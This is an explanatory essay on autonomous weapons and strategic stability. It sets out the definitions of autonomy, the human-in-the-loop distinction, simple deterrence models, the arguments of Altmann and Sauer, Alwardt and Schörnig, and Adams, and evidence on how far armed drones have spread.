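# Autonomous weapons, strategic stability and the decline of human decision-making in war

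## What strategic stability and autonomy in weapons mean

Autonomous weapons find and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Armed forces want them because the weapons need fewer personnel, keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to the operator, and react faster than remotely piloted machines, since no signal has to travel to a distant operator and back. Much of the argument over them concerns the legal and ethical questions of whether software can tell a soldier from a civilian and who is responsible for a wrongful killing. A separate worry is that they could make war more likely. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer examined this question in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) because, they wrote, it had received little systematic study. The question involves terms from both weapons policy and Cold War nuclear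 strategy.

### Autonomous and automatic weapons

Discussions of autonomous weapons usually start from the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". The key word is "select". A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by its gunner is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance, because a person selected the target. A drone that patrols a valley and attacks whatever matches its stored profile of a tank is autonomous. The department's 2023 revision kept this definition and dropped only the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. The change means little because the new text defines an operator as a person.

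The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same definition and also describes how the weapons work. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radar signals, and that a match with a general "target profile" triggers the attack. Whoever switches the weapon on therefore cannot determine in advance exactly whom or what it will strike, as the ICRC (2026) has since stressed.

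By this standard some autonomous weapons are decades old. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US Navy ships, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself, because a missile skimming the sea leaves the crew only seconds to react. Altmann and Sauer prefer to call such defences automatic, because they sit in one place or on a ship or trailer, fire at objects rather than people, and repeat pre-set actions in a narrow and predictable setting. They reserve "autonomous" for weapons that will operate unsupervised for long periods in open and changing surroundings, against many kinds of target including people. They therefore wrote in 2017 that autonomous weapons were not yet operational, while the ICRC, which counts close-in guns and even land mines, says autonomous weapons are already in use. The Pentagon's 2012 rules fell between these two positions. They excluded mines but treated a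 supervised defensive gun as an autonomous weapon. The services could develop such a gun through ordinary channels if it protected a crewed base or vehicle from sudden or massed attack and did not select people as targets. Most other lethal autonomous weapons needed approval from three of the department's most senior officials, before development and again before fielding.

The narrower usage is more helpful for questions of war and peace, because a gun that fires only at missiles already heading for its ship could start a fight in far fewer situations than a drone searching for targets over a disputed border.

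Still, no sharp line separates the two classes. Altmann and Sauer admit a considerable grey area, and give the example of a defensive system that automatically targets the source of incoming fire, which could count as defence or attack. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, is also hard to classify. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. It attacks only radar transmitters, so its target list is as short as that of Phalanx, but it travels into enemy territory to find them. The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, goes further. According to Ukrainian intelligence, it can use artificial intelligence to recognise, select and attack targets without radio contact. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) also treats autonomy as a spectrum, and places a weapon on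 it by how much control the operator keeps over finding, following and attacking a target.

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also unclear. The Pentagon lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of coordinating drones against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, the directive doesn't make clear whether a person or the software has selected those targets. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants the definition to cover more than drones and munitions. Its *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which merges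 sensor feeds and picks targets is itself a weapon system.

### In, on and out of the loop

A second way to describe autonomy is by a person's role in "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop watches and can stop an attack, but the weapon doesn't need approval. A person out of the loop can neither approve nor stop an attack. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its category of operator-supervised ones.

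In practice, an operator is "in" the loop if the weapon holds fire when they do nothing, and "on" the loop if it fires anyway. A weapon with an operator in the loop therefore also holds fire if the radio link is lost. The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed this way, so that after losing contact they would not go on to attack targets that no operator had chosen. An operator on the loop can veto an attack only if there is time to do so. In an exchange that lasts two seconds, they are effectively out of the loop, even though they count as on it under the regulations. The ICRC reports that a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time today and can intervene, but this is less reassuring when the operator has so little time to act.

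The same weapon can also fit more than one category. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The Altius is therefore capable of operating as an autonomous weapon, but is kept semi-autonomous by a rule that an order could change.

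Outsiders may not be able to tell which rule is in force. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya's civil war, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which hunted convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out such strikes from start to finish. A rival state watching an unfamiliar drone approach in a crisis would face the same uncertainty and have less time to resolve it.

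### Deterrence and its two kinds of instability

Deterrence means keeping a rival from attacking by making it expect that the attack will fail or bring losses that outweigh the gains. Between nuclear powers it depends above all on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missile submarines are the standard means, since an attacker is very unlikely to find and sink them all at once. A government that trusts its second strike can wait to see whether an alarm is false, because it can still retaliate if the attack is real.

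A government without that trust has to consider that any missiles it does not use may be destroyed within the hour. One response is launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before the enemy warheads land. Altmann and Sauer put the time available at 10 to 30 minutes. In that time someone has to confirm the report, reach the head of government and obtain a decision. They trace much of the Cold War pressure towards launch on warning to missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. One such missile could destroy several of the other side's missiles in their silos, which gave an advantage to whoever fired first.

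Strategic stability is the absence of this sort of pressure. The political scientist Michael Horowitz says the idea is much clearer in the abstract than in its specifics. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) defines it as a situation in which rivals see no need to start or escalate a war unless they do so deliberately. Under this definition, a state may still go to war if it decides that its core interests leave no alternative. A stable situation excludes inadvertent escalation, the slide into a war, or into a more violent stage of one, that no leader intended.

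Instability comes in two forms, which Altmann and Sauer define using a 1985 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, then the US Congress's technical advisory body. Arms-race stability concerns "the effect of planned deployments on the scope and pace of the arms race". A new weapon is destabilising in this sense if a rival is likely to respond with a deployment of its own, prompting the first side to build still more. Altmann and Sauer consider this process most dangerous when a new technology promises a clear military advantage and seems close at hand, because each side then reacts to guesses about the other's progress as well as to what it can observe.

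Crisis stability concerns the days or minutes in which war may break out. The Office judged it by how far the makeup of each side's forces would "reduce incentives to initiate the use of nuclear weapons" in a crisis. A weapon harms crisis stability if it gives a government reasons to attack before it has had time to gather reliable information and weigh the alternatives. The concept also applies to conventional forces. One aim of the 1990 treaty that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe was to eliminate the capability for surprise attack. Altmann and Sauer also extend the concept to escalation within a war, particularly from conventional to nuclear weapons.

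Each kind of instability can worsen the other. The arms race produced the multiple-warhead missile, which made crises more dangerous. Fear of a disarming strike in a crisis then gave both superpowers a reason to spread their warheads across more kinds of delivery system, including submarines.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Around 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic explanation of how two governments that both want peace could end up at war, which he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because the other might, and each knows that the other is thinking the same thing.

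A small calculation shows the structure. It is a simplified illustration and not Schelling's own model. Two states confront each other, and each can strike or wait. Striking first costs a state *a*, mainly through the retaliation that follows. Being struck first costs it *b*, which is larger. If both wait, neither pays anything. Let *p* be the probability, in one state's estimate, that its rival will attack. Waiting then has an expected cost of *p* × *b*, and striking has a cost of *a*. Striking first is the cheaper choice when

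*p* × *b* > *a*, that is, when *p* > *a*/*b*.

With *a* = 40 and *b* = 100, the threshold is 0.4. A state that puts the risk of attack at 0.3 expects to lose 30 by waiting and 40 by striking, so it waits. At 0.5 it expects to lose 50 by waiting, so it strikes, even though neither state would have lost anything if both had held back.

But *p* depends on the rival's own fear. Suppose neither state knows the other's exact threshold, and each assumes it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. A rival whose fear is *q* attacks if its threshold is below *q*, and for values in that range the chance of this is (*q* − 0.2)/0.4. Now an ambiguous radar track raises one state's fear to 0.36, which is still under its threshold of 0.4. The rival learns of the alarm and calculates that the first state's chance of attacking is 0.16/0.4, or 0.40. The first state then calculates that a rival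 with a fear of 0.40 has a 0.50 chance of attacking. This is above the first state's threshold, so it attacks.

If the radar track had raised the first state's fear only to 0.30, the same calculation would have given 0.25, then 0.125, then zero, and the alarm would have died away. The tipping point in this example is one third, so a slight difference in the initial fear determines whether the result is calm or war, even though neither government becomes more hostile at any stage.

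Weapons can change every quantity in the calculation. A secure second strike makes attacking first nearly as bad as being attacked. With *a* = 90, the threshold rises to 0.9, so only near-certainty of attack would justify striking first. A weapon able to destroy most of the rival's missiles by surprise lowers the threshold, to 0.2 if *a* = 20. Software that misclassifies an exercise as an attack raises *p*. Governments need time to bring *p* back down, by checking the radar or telephoning the other capital, and a fast enough exchange leaves no time for that. The model omits many things, including leaders' reluctance to start a war. The Cold War's crises passed without a nuclear first strike, which suggests that real thresholds were higher than 0.4 or real fears lower.

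### Four views

Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons worsen both kinds of instability, by setting off an arms race and making crises harder to control. Thomas Adams, a retired US Army officer, argued in 2001 that war was becoming too fast and complex for people to direct, even if they wanted to. Horowitz argues that the effect depends on how much a nuclear state trusts its second-strike capability, since the more it does, the less likely it is to automate in dangerous ways. Others expect autonomy to strengthen deterrence, for instance by making defence or retaliation more certain.

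Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether opposing machines would escalate a confrontation that nobody ordered, and whether humans in their place would have stopped it. They also disagree about whether leaders attack more readily when none of their own soldiers are at risk, how many decisions have already passed to machines, and whether states could agree on limits and check that others keep them.

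## Altmann and Sauer: autonomous weapons make war more likely

Altmann and Sauer set out their argument in the journal *Survival* in 2017, a year after sketching it in a blog post, *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on “killer robots”*. They expect that once one leading military power deploys autonomous weapons, its rivals will follow. War could then start by accident, if opposing machines react to each other faster than people can intervene. A state could also start one deliberately, because it would lose less in a surprise attack and the attack would be harder to stop.

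### An arms race with few points of control

Altmann and Sauer expect armed forces to remove the person from the decision to fire, because the slower machine will tend to lose. When a drone has a remote pilot, the radio link can add a delay of up to a few seconds, and the pilot may need minutes to think. A drone whose own software decides when to fire avoids both delays. Their view gained some support in August 2020, when an AI program beat an Air Force pilot five to nil in a simulated dogfight organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The simulation was much more orderly than real airspace, however.

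In March 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not give machines the authority to kill, and would delegate decisions only where events outpace human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he said it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how best to compete. Altmann and Sauer take this to mean that the race for speed will inexorably end in delegation. Work was less definite, and said the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" the problem.

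The strength of the pressure depends on what a state would do if it knew that its rival was holding back. The Israeli science site Hayadan reports in *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements* that the Dutch defence minister has described the situation as a "prisoner's dilemma". In that game, each side gains by going ahead even when it is certain that the other will hold back. In the milder situation that Work described, the United States would hold back for as long as its rivals did.

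Some invented scores show the difference. Suppose a state scores 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it alone delegates, 1 if both delegate and 0 if only its rival does. Let *r* be the state's estimate of the probability that its rival will delegate. Holding back then scores 4(1 − *r*) on average and delegating scores 3(1 − *r*) + *r*, so holding back is better while *r* is below one half. If delegating alone scores 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and delegating is better at every value of *r*. With the original scores, two states that trusted each other could both hold back. But such trust is hard to establish, because a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may look identical from outside and differ only in a software setting. In their blog post, Altmann and Sauer asked who would tolerate a "killer robot gap", echoing the supposed missile gap that alarmed Americans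 around 1960.

A race also requires that the followers can keep up. A lead in autonomous weapons would not last long, because the technology is much harder to control than nuclear technology. A nuclear programme needs uranium, centrifuges and other specialised equipment, and governments can restrict the trade in them. Autonomy needs sensors, processors and software, most of which civilian industry already makes. Altmann and Sauer give the example of lidar, the laser sensor that self-driving cars use to detect their surroundings. Its price had recently dropped from five figures to a few hundred dollars, and the units had become smaller and tougher. Software is even harder to contain, since a spy who breaks into a network can copy it at almost no cost.

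They also point out that even a crude autonomous weapon can be usable. The United States and Israel are researching how to make autonomous systems comply with the laws of war, which is difficult. A less scrupulous government or an armed group can skip that work. Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that engineers could already convert a remotely controlled drone to fire whenever a simple algorithm recognised a pattern. They concluded that any country developing its own armed drones could also obtain autonomous weapons of some military value.

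Sauer later came to prefer the term "diffusion" to "proliferation". In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) argues that "proliferation" suggests a spread from one or a few origins, as with nuclear weapons, whereas the hardware and software for autonomy come from many places at once and are often sold openly.

Commanders also have a selfish reason to keep a person involved, which Altmann and Sauer mention only briefly. Autonomous weapons might attack their own side too fast for anyone to intervene. Whether this risk outweighs the pressure to remove people is likely to vary by mission. A commander has more reason to fear such an error from a weapon flying over a crowded battlefield than from a lone submarine drone.

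### A false alarm between two swarms

Altmann and Sauer describe how swarms of autonomous weapons could start a war by accident. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated 103 small drones, called Perdix, that made decisions collectively and adjusted their formation in flight. In Altmann and Sauer's scenario, two rivals in a severe political crisis have armed swarms close to each other. One swarm could destroy the other with a coordinated attack in the few seconds that a missile takes to arrive. A swarm that waits for a person's approval to respond may be destroyed before the approval comes. Its programmers therefore have to decide in advance which signs of attack should make it evade and which should make it shoot.

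Sunlight then glints off a surface, and the first swarm's software misclassifies the glint as the flame of a rocket and fires. The second swarm detects a real attack and fires back, as its designers intended. After the first mistaken shot, each swarm responds correctly to what the other is doing. An abrupt manoeuvre or a simple malfunction could start the same sequence.

More testing would not remove the danger, because each side keeps its software secret and the other can test its swarm only against guesses about it. Altmann and Sauer conclude that nobody could foresee every outcome of an encounter between swarms. They cite runaway interactions between stock-trading programs as a civilian parallel. They also contrast the swarms' interactions with Cold War false alarms, which people had at least a few minutes to check.

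But Altmann and Sauer move quickly from the clash between swarms to "escalation from crisis to war" and say little about who would take the steps in between. A fight that destroys drones becomes a war only if something further happens. The swarms might hit a crewed ship or a radar station, or a government might mistake the other side's shots for a deliberate attack and order a larger response. In the second case, a person makes the decision that starts the war, possibly with hours to think about it.

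### Why striking first could look cheaper

A war could start deliberately because, Altmann and Sauer argue, three features of autonomous swarms together give a state a strong incentive to attack first. An attacker risks no crews, which makes using force politically easier, especially in democracies. The drones can be cheap enough to throw away, and the Pentagon planned to 3D-print later generations of its Perdix drones in large batches. A swarm is also hard to defend against because it can attack from many directions at once and keeps working after losing some of its drones.

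The simple model of reciprocal fear shows how large the effect could be. In the model, a government attacks when its estimate of the danger exceeds *a*/*b*, its losses from striking first divided by its losses from being struck first. If swarms cut *a* from 40 to 20 while *b* stays at 100, this threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A government that puts the danger at 0.3 would have waited before, but would now attack even though its estimate hasn't changed.

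If both sides have swarms, small alarms also become more dangerous. Suppose, as before, that without swarms each state thinks its rival's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. An alarm then dies away unless it raises one side's fear above one third. Halving *a* halves every threshold, so the range becomes 0.1 to 0.3, and a rival whose fear is *q* attacks with probability (*q* − 0.1)/0.2. The tipping point drops from one third to one eighth. Without swarms, an alarm that raises one state's fear to 0.15 fades at once. With swarms on both sides, the rival calculates a 0.25 chance that this state will attack. The first state then calculates a 0.75 chance that a rival with that much fear will attack, so it strikes.

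However, it is far from certain that *a* would fall this much. Most of an attacker's losses from striking first come from the retaliation that follows. Safe crews and cheap drones reduce the losses in the attack itself but don't prevent retaliation, so a large fall in *a* depends mainly on whether swarms can destroy the forces the victim would use to retaliate. Small drones carry a few hundred grams of explosive at most. Altmann and Sauer accept that this limits the damage, and suggest that attackers would target political and military leaders or sensitive equipment such as antennas, including those that serve nuclear forces.

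The same features might also lower *b*. A state that loses cheap drones in a surprise attack suffers less than one that loses aircraft and their pilots. If *b* fell to 50 while *a* fell to 20, the threshold would be back at 0.4.

Altmann and Sauer concede that none of the three features alone brings anything radically new to military decisions, and that a weapon's low price alone does not make anyone more likely to use it. Their argument depends on the combination of features. They also accept that the escalation mechanism applies only when both sides have autonomous weapons, since a swarm cannot get into a runaway exchange with an enemy that has none. This condition excludes much of the recent use of drones, such as strikes on insurgents, but it is becoming easier to meet. Wired-Gov's *Clear Warning* (2026) describes the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, as the first major war between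 states in which both sides used drones and loitering munitions from the start.

### Deductions and forecasts

Altmann and Sauer had no weapons to study in 2017 that met their own definition of autonomous, so they reasoned from drones, markets and the Cold War. Parts of their argument are deductions. If a machine has to respond within a second and a person needs longer, no person can approve the response. If neither side can test its software against the other's, they can't be sure how the two will interact. Experience can't refute these deductions, but it can show whether the situations they assume ever arise, such as a commander stationing a swarm beside an enemy's and leaving it free to fire.

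Altmann and Sauer also make assumptions about how people behave. They assume that rivals will copy one another, that leaders use force more readily when no crews are at risk, and that people would have halted an exchange that machines would continue. Any of these assumptions could be false. Their forecast that the technology would spread is the easiest to check, because nine years have passed since they made it.

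### How far armed drones have spread

Altmann and Sauer counted two states with armed drones in 2001 and ten in 2016: China, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Nigeria, Pakistan, Somalia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Fortune's *These countries have armed drones* (2016) also reported at least ten, and credited the recent growth largely to Chinese technology, which was cheaper and easier to buy than American technology.

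The best later figures come from a British monitoring group that has applied roughly one rule for years. It counts large drones that return to base and fly again, such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) found 26 countries with such drones, four of which might not have had them in working order. By March 2025 the total was 48, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). The latest list, Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), updated in November, has 54 entries. (MALE stands for "medium altitude, long endurance".)

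The rise from 26 to 54 in four and a half years is a better measure than the rise from ten, because the 2016 figure of ten comes from a different list. South Africa, for example, is among the ten but not the 54. The total of 54 is too high in that it includes Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan, which may have bought their drones for prestige and may not be able to use them. It also leaves out one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit their targets, and this omission makes it much too low because both sides in Ukraine use them in great numbers.

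The Australian Army Research Centre puts the number of nations with armed drones at more than 40 in 2024 and 118 "today". That many countries can hardly have acquired armed drones so quickly, and the larger figure probably rests on a broader definition. It is close to the estimate in *Uncrewed military systems*, an online course from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, that more than 100 countries have developed or bought military drones, armed or not. According to the course, nobody working from public sources can now keep track of who has bought what. The forecast of rapid spread was right by any of these measures.

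The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium also explains why controls on supply failed. They covered only some producers and encouraged others to enter the market. In 1987 a group of mostly Western states set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement to limit exports of missiles and drones. Under its strictest category, members refuse almost all sales of drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. For many years the United States sold its best armed drones only to its closest allies. China, which is not a member, sold to others. Turkey could not buy American models, so it developed its own and became one of the most popular suppliers. Drone Wars UK reports that 24 countries have obtained their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021. In 2020 the United States loosened its interpretation of the rules, partly to help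 American companies compete.

Parts have proved somewhat easier to restrict than Altmann and Sauer expected. *UAVs* (2026), by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, concludes that neither Russia nor Ukraine could sustain its present drone output without affordable foreign microelectronics, motors and batteries. Western sanctions have hampered Russia, and Chinese export limits have hampered Ukraine. Both have responded by making more parts at home and buying others through intermediaries. China has also steadily tightened its limits on exports of critical materials since 2020, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) notes that several of the largest arms companies call this a major risk. A few governments can therefore make drones scarcer and more expensive for a time, but so far they have not stopped either side in Ukraine from building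 them in enormous numbers.

The number of countries with armed drones confirms that the technology is easy to obtain, but gives only patchy support to the idea of an arms race, in which one state's purchase prompts its rival to buy. Many of Turkey's new customers, such as Mali and Burkina Faso, use their drones against insurgents, so their purchases are little evidence of rivalry between states. A few cases fit the theory better. Serbia had planned to buy Turkish drones but angrily dropped the deal after Turkey supplied them to Kosovo, and in September 2026 it opened a plant to assemble Israeli ones. Morocco and Algeria, which are at odds over Western Sahara, have both expanded their fleets.

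The evidence of a race among the larger powers is better. Harici's *Pentagon warns China and Russia lead US in autonomous weapons development*, a Turkish outlet's summary of *New York Times* reporting, describes vehicles that a manufacturer built in direct response to autonomous systems China had shown at a parade. The US administration has asked for more than $13 billion in additional funding for autonomous systems. IISS found that each side in Ukraine often copies the other's innovations. New ways to jam drones or resist jamming can appear there within days. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* adds that the surge in drones has set off a parallel race in countermeasures.

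### Who has weapons that choose their own targets

Most armed drones still have a remote pilot, so they are not yet the autonomous weapons in the forecast. Nobody has a comparable count of states with weapons that select targets themselves. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against such weapons, found more companies in more countries developing them. Harici names Russia, Ukraine, India, Israel and Iran as investors, besides the United States and China. At least two of these countries, Israel and Russia, have fielded weapons that can find and attack a target alone. Israel has the Harpy, which hunts radars, and Russia has the V2U. Some have claimed the same ability for Ukraine's GOGOL-M, a drone that carries smaller attack drones, but IISS found few confirmed technical details.

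Experts disagree on how widely such weapons are used. SIPRI includes autonomous weapons and drone swarms among the means of war now in routine use. But the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), considers it still unclear whether fully autonomous weapons have killed anyone in battle, partly because states and manufacturers will not say. The two institutes may simply mean different things by "autonomous".

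A strike in July 2026, two months after the Finnish paper, is the clearest candidate so far. A Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation* (Rosenquist, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report on the strike. According to Ukrainian investigators and experts who examined the wreckage, an onboard AI system guided the drone. Operators had programmed it to fly to the area, but its software reportedly chose what to hit. The software ran on a Jetson Orin, a commercial computer module made by the American company Nvidia. If the account is right, it supports the claim that civilian parts can make a weapon autonomous, even in a country under sanctions.

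Swarms, on which both the accident scenario and much of the first-strike argument depend, have developed more slowly. According to IISS, Ukrainian officials have stressed that software and hardware problems make autonomous swarms unlikely soon. Some elements of swarming are appearing, however. In one attack, several V2U drones circled together before striking, and brightly coloured wing markings may have helped them recognise one another and keep their positions. Russia has also fitted some long-range attack drones and decoys with Chinese modems that could let them exchange data in flight. These capabilities are still far from those of two swarms that manoeuvre against each other and fire without human approval.

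Cheap drones are not always hard to stop, either. Ukrainian pilots of small attack drones complain of low hit rates and weak warheads. Iran's drone attacks on Israel in 2024 and 2025 failed, according to IISS, while Israel succeeded against Iranian air defences and missile launchers in 2025 by combining drones with other forces. These cases show that large numbers of cheap drones are not enough to defeat a strong defence, but they don't refute Altmann and Sauer, because the drones were not autonomous swarms.

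### From autonomous weapons to faster war

The German arms-control researchers Christian Alwardt and Niklas Schörnig later broadened the security argument. The campaign against autonomous weapons had relied mainly on law and ethics, and had won over about thirty states, but few of those with the most advanced technology. Alwardt and Schörnig thought that appealing to these states' own security would work better. The legal objection grows weaker if software gets better at telling soldiers from civilians, and it hardly applies to a drone that hunts warships far out at sea. The security objection still applies in both cases, because even a weapon that complies with the laws of war can start a war.

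They also shifted attention from the weapons to the pace of military action as a whole. Suppose a commander approves every attack but relies on a picture of the battlefield that software assembles from large amounts of live data. In a fast-moving crisis the commander has no time to check this picture, so the software shapes the decision even though a person makes it. A rival that decides faster puts pressure on everyone else to automate more of the process. Armed forces don't want to lose control of their units, but each gives up a little more control to keep pace, in what Alwardt and Schörnig call an "automation spiral".

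Software also makes it harder for rivals to reassure each other. During the Cold War, parity contributed much to stability, because equal numbers made a surprise attack equally risky for both sides. Limits on troops in a given area helped too, since an army then had to gather before attacking, which took time and would attract attention. Better software can make a force more effective without adding tanks or aircraft that the other side could count. Alwardt and Schörnig argue that even a rumour that one side has gained such an advantage can make the other respond.

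A state that cannot match its rival's autonomous weapons might respond with cyberattacks or by relying more heavily on nuclear weapons. Altmann and Sauer concede that two swarms cannot escalate against each other if only one side has them. Even then, the weaker state may adopt a more dangerous nuclear posture to compensate.

Alwardt and Schörnig concede that some uses of autonomous weapons make military sense and that a complete ban may not be feasible for now. They would make slowing down military action the main goal of arms control, and treat human control as a welcome result. They point out that a rule that merely required a person to make the decision could fail if drugs or implants one day allowed soldiers to think and act much faster.

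## Thomas Adams: war is becoming too fast and complex for people to direct

Alwardt and Schörnig hoped that governments could agree to slow war down. Much earlier, in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, Adams (2001) had doubted that anyone could keep it at a human pace. He argued that the weapons and information systems then in development would leave people unable to direct the fighting, although nobody had decided that machines should direct it. A publisher's *About the Contributors* page describes Adams as a retired lieutenant colonel who specialised in military intelligence in the special operations forces, served from Vietnam to Bosnia and earned a doctorate in political science. *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, published the article and reprinted it in 2011.

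Altmann and Sauer ask whether autonomous weapons make war more likely, while Adams was concerned with who directs a war once it has begun. The two questions are connected because an accidental clash is much more dangerous if nobody is able to stop it.

### War outside "human space"

Adams borrowed the term "human space" from the political scientist Robert Bunker. In *Five-Dimensional (Cyber) Warfighting*, Bunker (1998) imagined an enemy of the 2020s, a network of criminals and fighters with no state behind it, that could not beat the US Army in open battle and so looked for somewhere else to fight. Soldiers traditionally fight in the three dimensions of physical space, which Bunker called "humanspace", and in time, the fourth. He added a fifth, "cyberspace", which included computer networks and everything else beyond the range of the senses. A fighter in civilian clothes five metres from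 a soldier is in effect thousands of kilometres away, because the soldier cannot tell him from a civilian.

Through most of history, Adams wrote, war consisted of people running, dodging and hurling things at one another, and even gunpowder only helped them to hurl things at enemies they could see and hear. Radar let a ship's crew fire at a green image on a screen. They still made the decision but relied on a machine for the evidence. The cruise missile flew a mission that had once needed a pilot, though a person still chose its target. Phalanx, the automatic gun that defends ships against missiles, could also decide when to fire. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot missiles as weapons that can, under set conditions, engage targets without a person firing each shot.

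The history was less orderly than this. Adams himself dates the first crude autonomous weapons to the last years of the First World War, when the US Navy and the Sperry Gyroscope Company experimented with pilotless aircraft, well before radar. But by 2001 machines could sense, move and fire without a person, and engineers were working on munitions that would do all three against moving targets on land.

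### Too fast, too small, too numerous

Adams expected the coming systems to be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct. He also expected them to create an environment too complex for people to direct and more data than anyone could absorb. These problems often occur together, but they have different causes, and some are easier to fix than others.

Speed is the simplest obstacle to human control, because training cannot help a person who needs longer to decide than a missile takes to arrive. Tiny machines have little room for a strong radio or a good camera, so a distant operator sees little of their surroundings. Large numbers of machines divide the operators' attention.

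A year earlier, in *The Real Military Revolution*, Adams (2000) had explained complexity by contrasting an army with a clock. A clock has many parts, but winding it always moves the hands in the same way. An army's units react to one another and to the enemy, so the same order can produce different results on different days. The more closely the units are linked, the more ways they can react. Adams illustrated this with Craig Reynolds's computer simulation of birds. Each simulated bird follows three rules: keep clear of other objects, match the speed and direction of nearby birds, and head for the middle of the group. Birds scattered at random soon form a flock that flows around obstacles, although the program contains no leader or plan for the flock. An officer commanding such a flock could change the rules but could not easily predict the result.

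The growth in data also reinforces itself, a problem Adams called "information pathology", a term he took from the military historian Martin van Creveld. As an army grows more complex, it needs more specialists, who ask for more information. The army then creates new staffs to supply it, which makes the army even more complex. In 2000 the US Army was testing Land Warrior, a set of equipment that gave each soldier a computer, two radios and a screen in front of one eye. Adams thought even a platoon commander, who leads a few dozen soldiers, could end up overwhelmed with data.

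Adams's solution in the 2000 article was to push decisions down the ranks. A general cannot follow hundreds of small fights in a city, so squads and individual soldiers would have to decide for themselves, and central control would be "someplace between difficult and impossible". But Adams also expected a single squad to operate its own flying and crawling robots. A sergeant with a dozen robots would face the general's problem on a smaller scale, with no lower rank to delegate to. By 2001 Adams expected the machines to take over many decisions.

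### How many operators would it take?

A simple calculation, which is not Adams's own, shows how quickly people can run out. Suppose *N* weapons each raise a decision every *T* seconds, and a person needs *t* seconds for each decision. The number of operators required is then

*N* × *t* / *T*.

If each of 100 weapons needs one decision per minute, and each decision takes an operator 12 seconds, the force needs 100 × 12 / 60, or 20 operators. If the fighting speeds up so that each weapon needs a decision every 6 seconds, the force needs 200 operators, or two per weapon, and it would be easier to give each weapon a crew.

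Even these figures are too low, because they assume that decisions arrive evenly. Suppose all 100 weapons detect a threat at once and each decision must be made within 20 seconds. Twenty operators who take 12 seconds per decision would answer only 20 weapons in time, because their second decisions would come after 24 seconds. Answering the other 80 in time would require 100 operators in total, most of whom would have little to do in quieter periods.

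If the deadline is 5 seconds, no number of operators is enough, because each one still needs 12 seconds. An army can therefore handle large numbers of weapons by hiring more people, but this will not make it respond faster.

Adding people doesn't solve the problem of complexity either. If 20 operators each control 5 of the 100 weapons, each can watch how the 10 pairs among those 5 interact, so together they watch 200 pairs. But 100 weapons form 4,950 pairs, so about 96 per cent of the possible interactions are between weapons with different operators. Most of these will be harmless, but nobody is responsible for noticing the harmful ones.

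The army could instead reduce the number of decisions. In the faster battle, 20 operators would be enough if each decision covered a group of ten weapons, or if software made nine in ten decisions and referred the rest to a person. War on the Rocks, a defence website, expects something like the first method, with people commanding the mission while machines carry out the separate tasks. PayPal had some success with the second in its early years. After failing to detect fraud automatically, its engineers wrote software that helped people find suspicious transactions. However, a fraud investigator can usually take longer than 12 seconds. Under both methods, a person remains in charge but no longer decides on most of the attacks.

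### Drift, and what is left to people

Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) quotes Adams's view that robotic weapons were leading somewhere that people might not wish to go but "probably are unable to avoid". He did not expect a government to hold a debate and then hand the conduct of war to machines.

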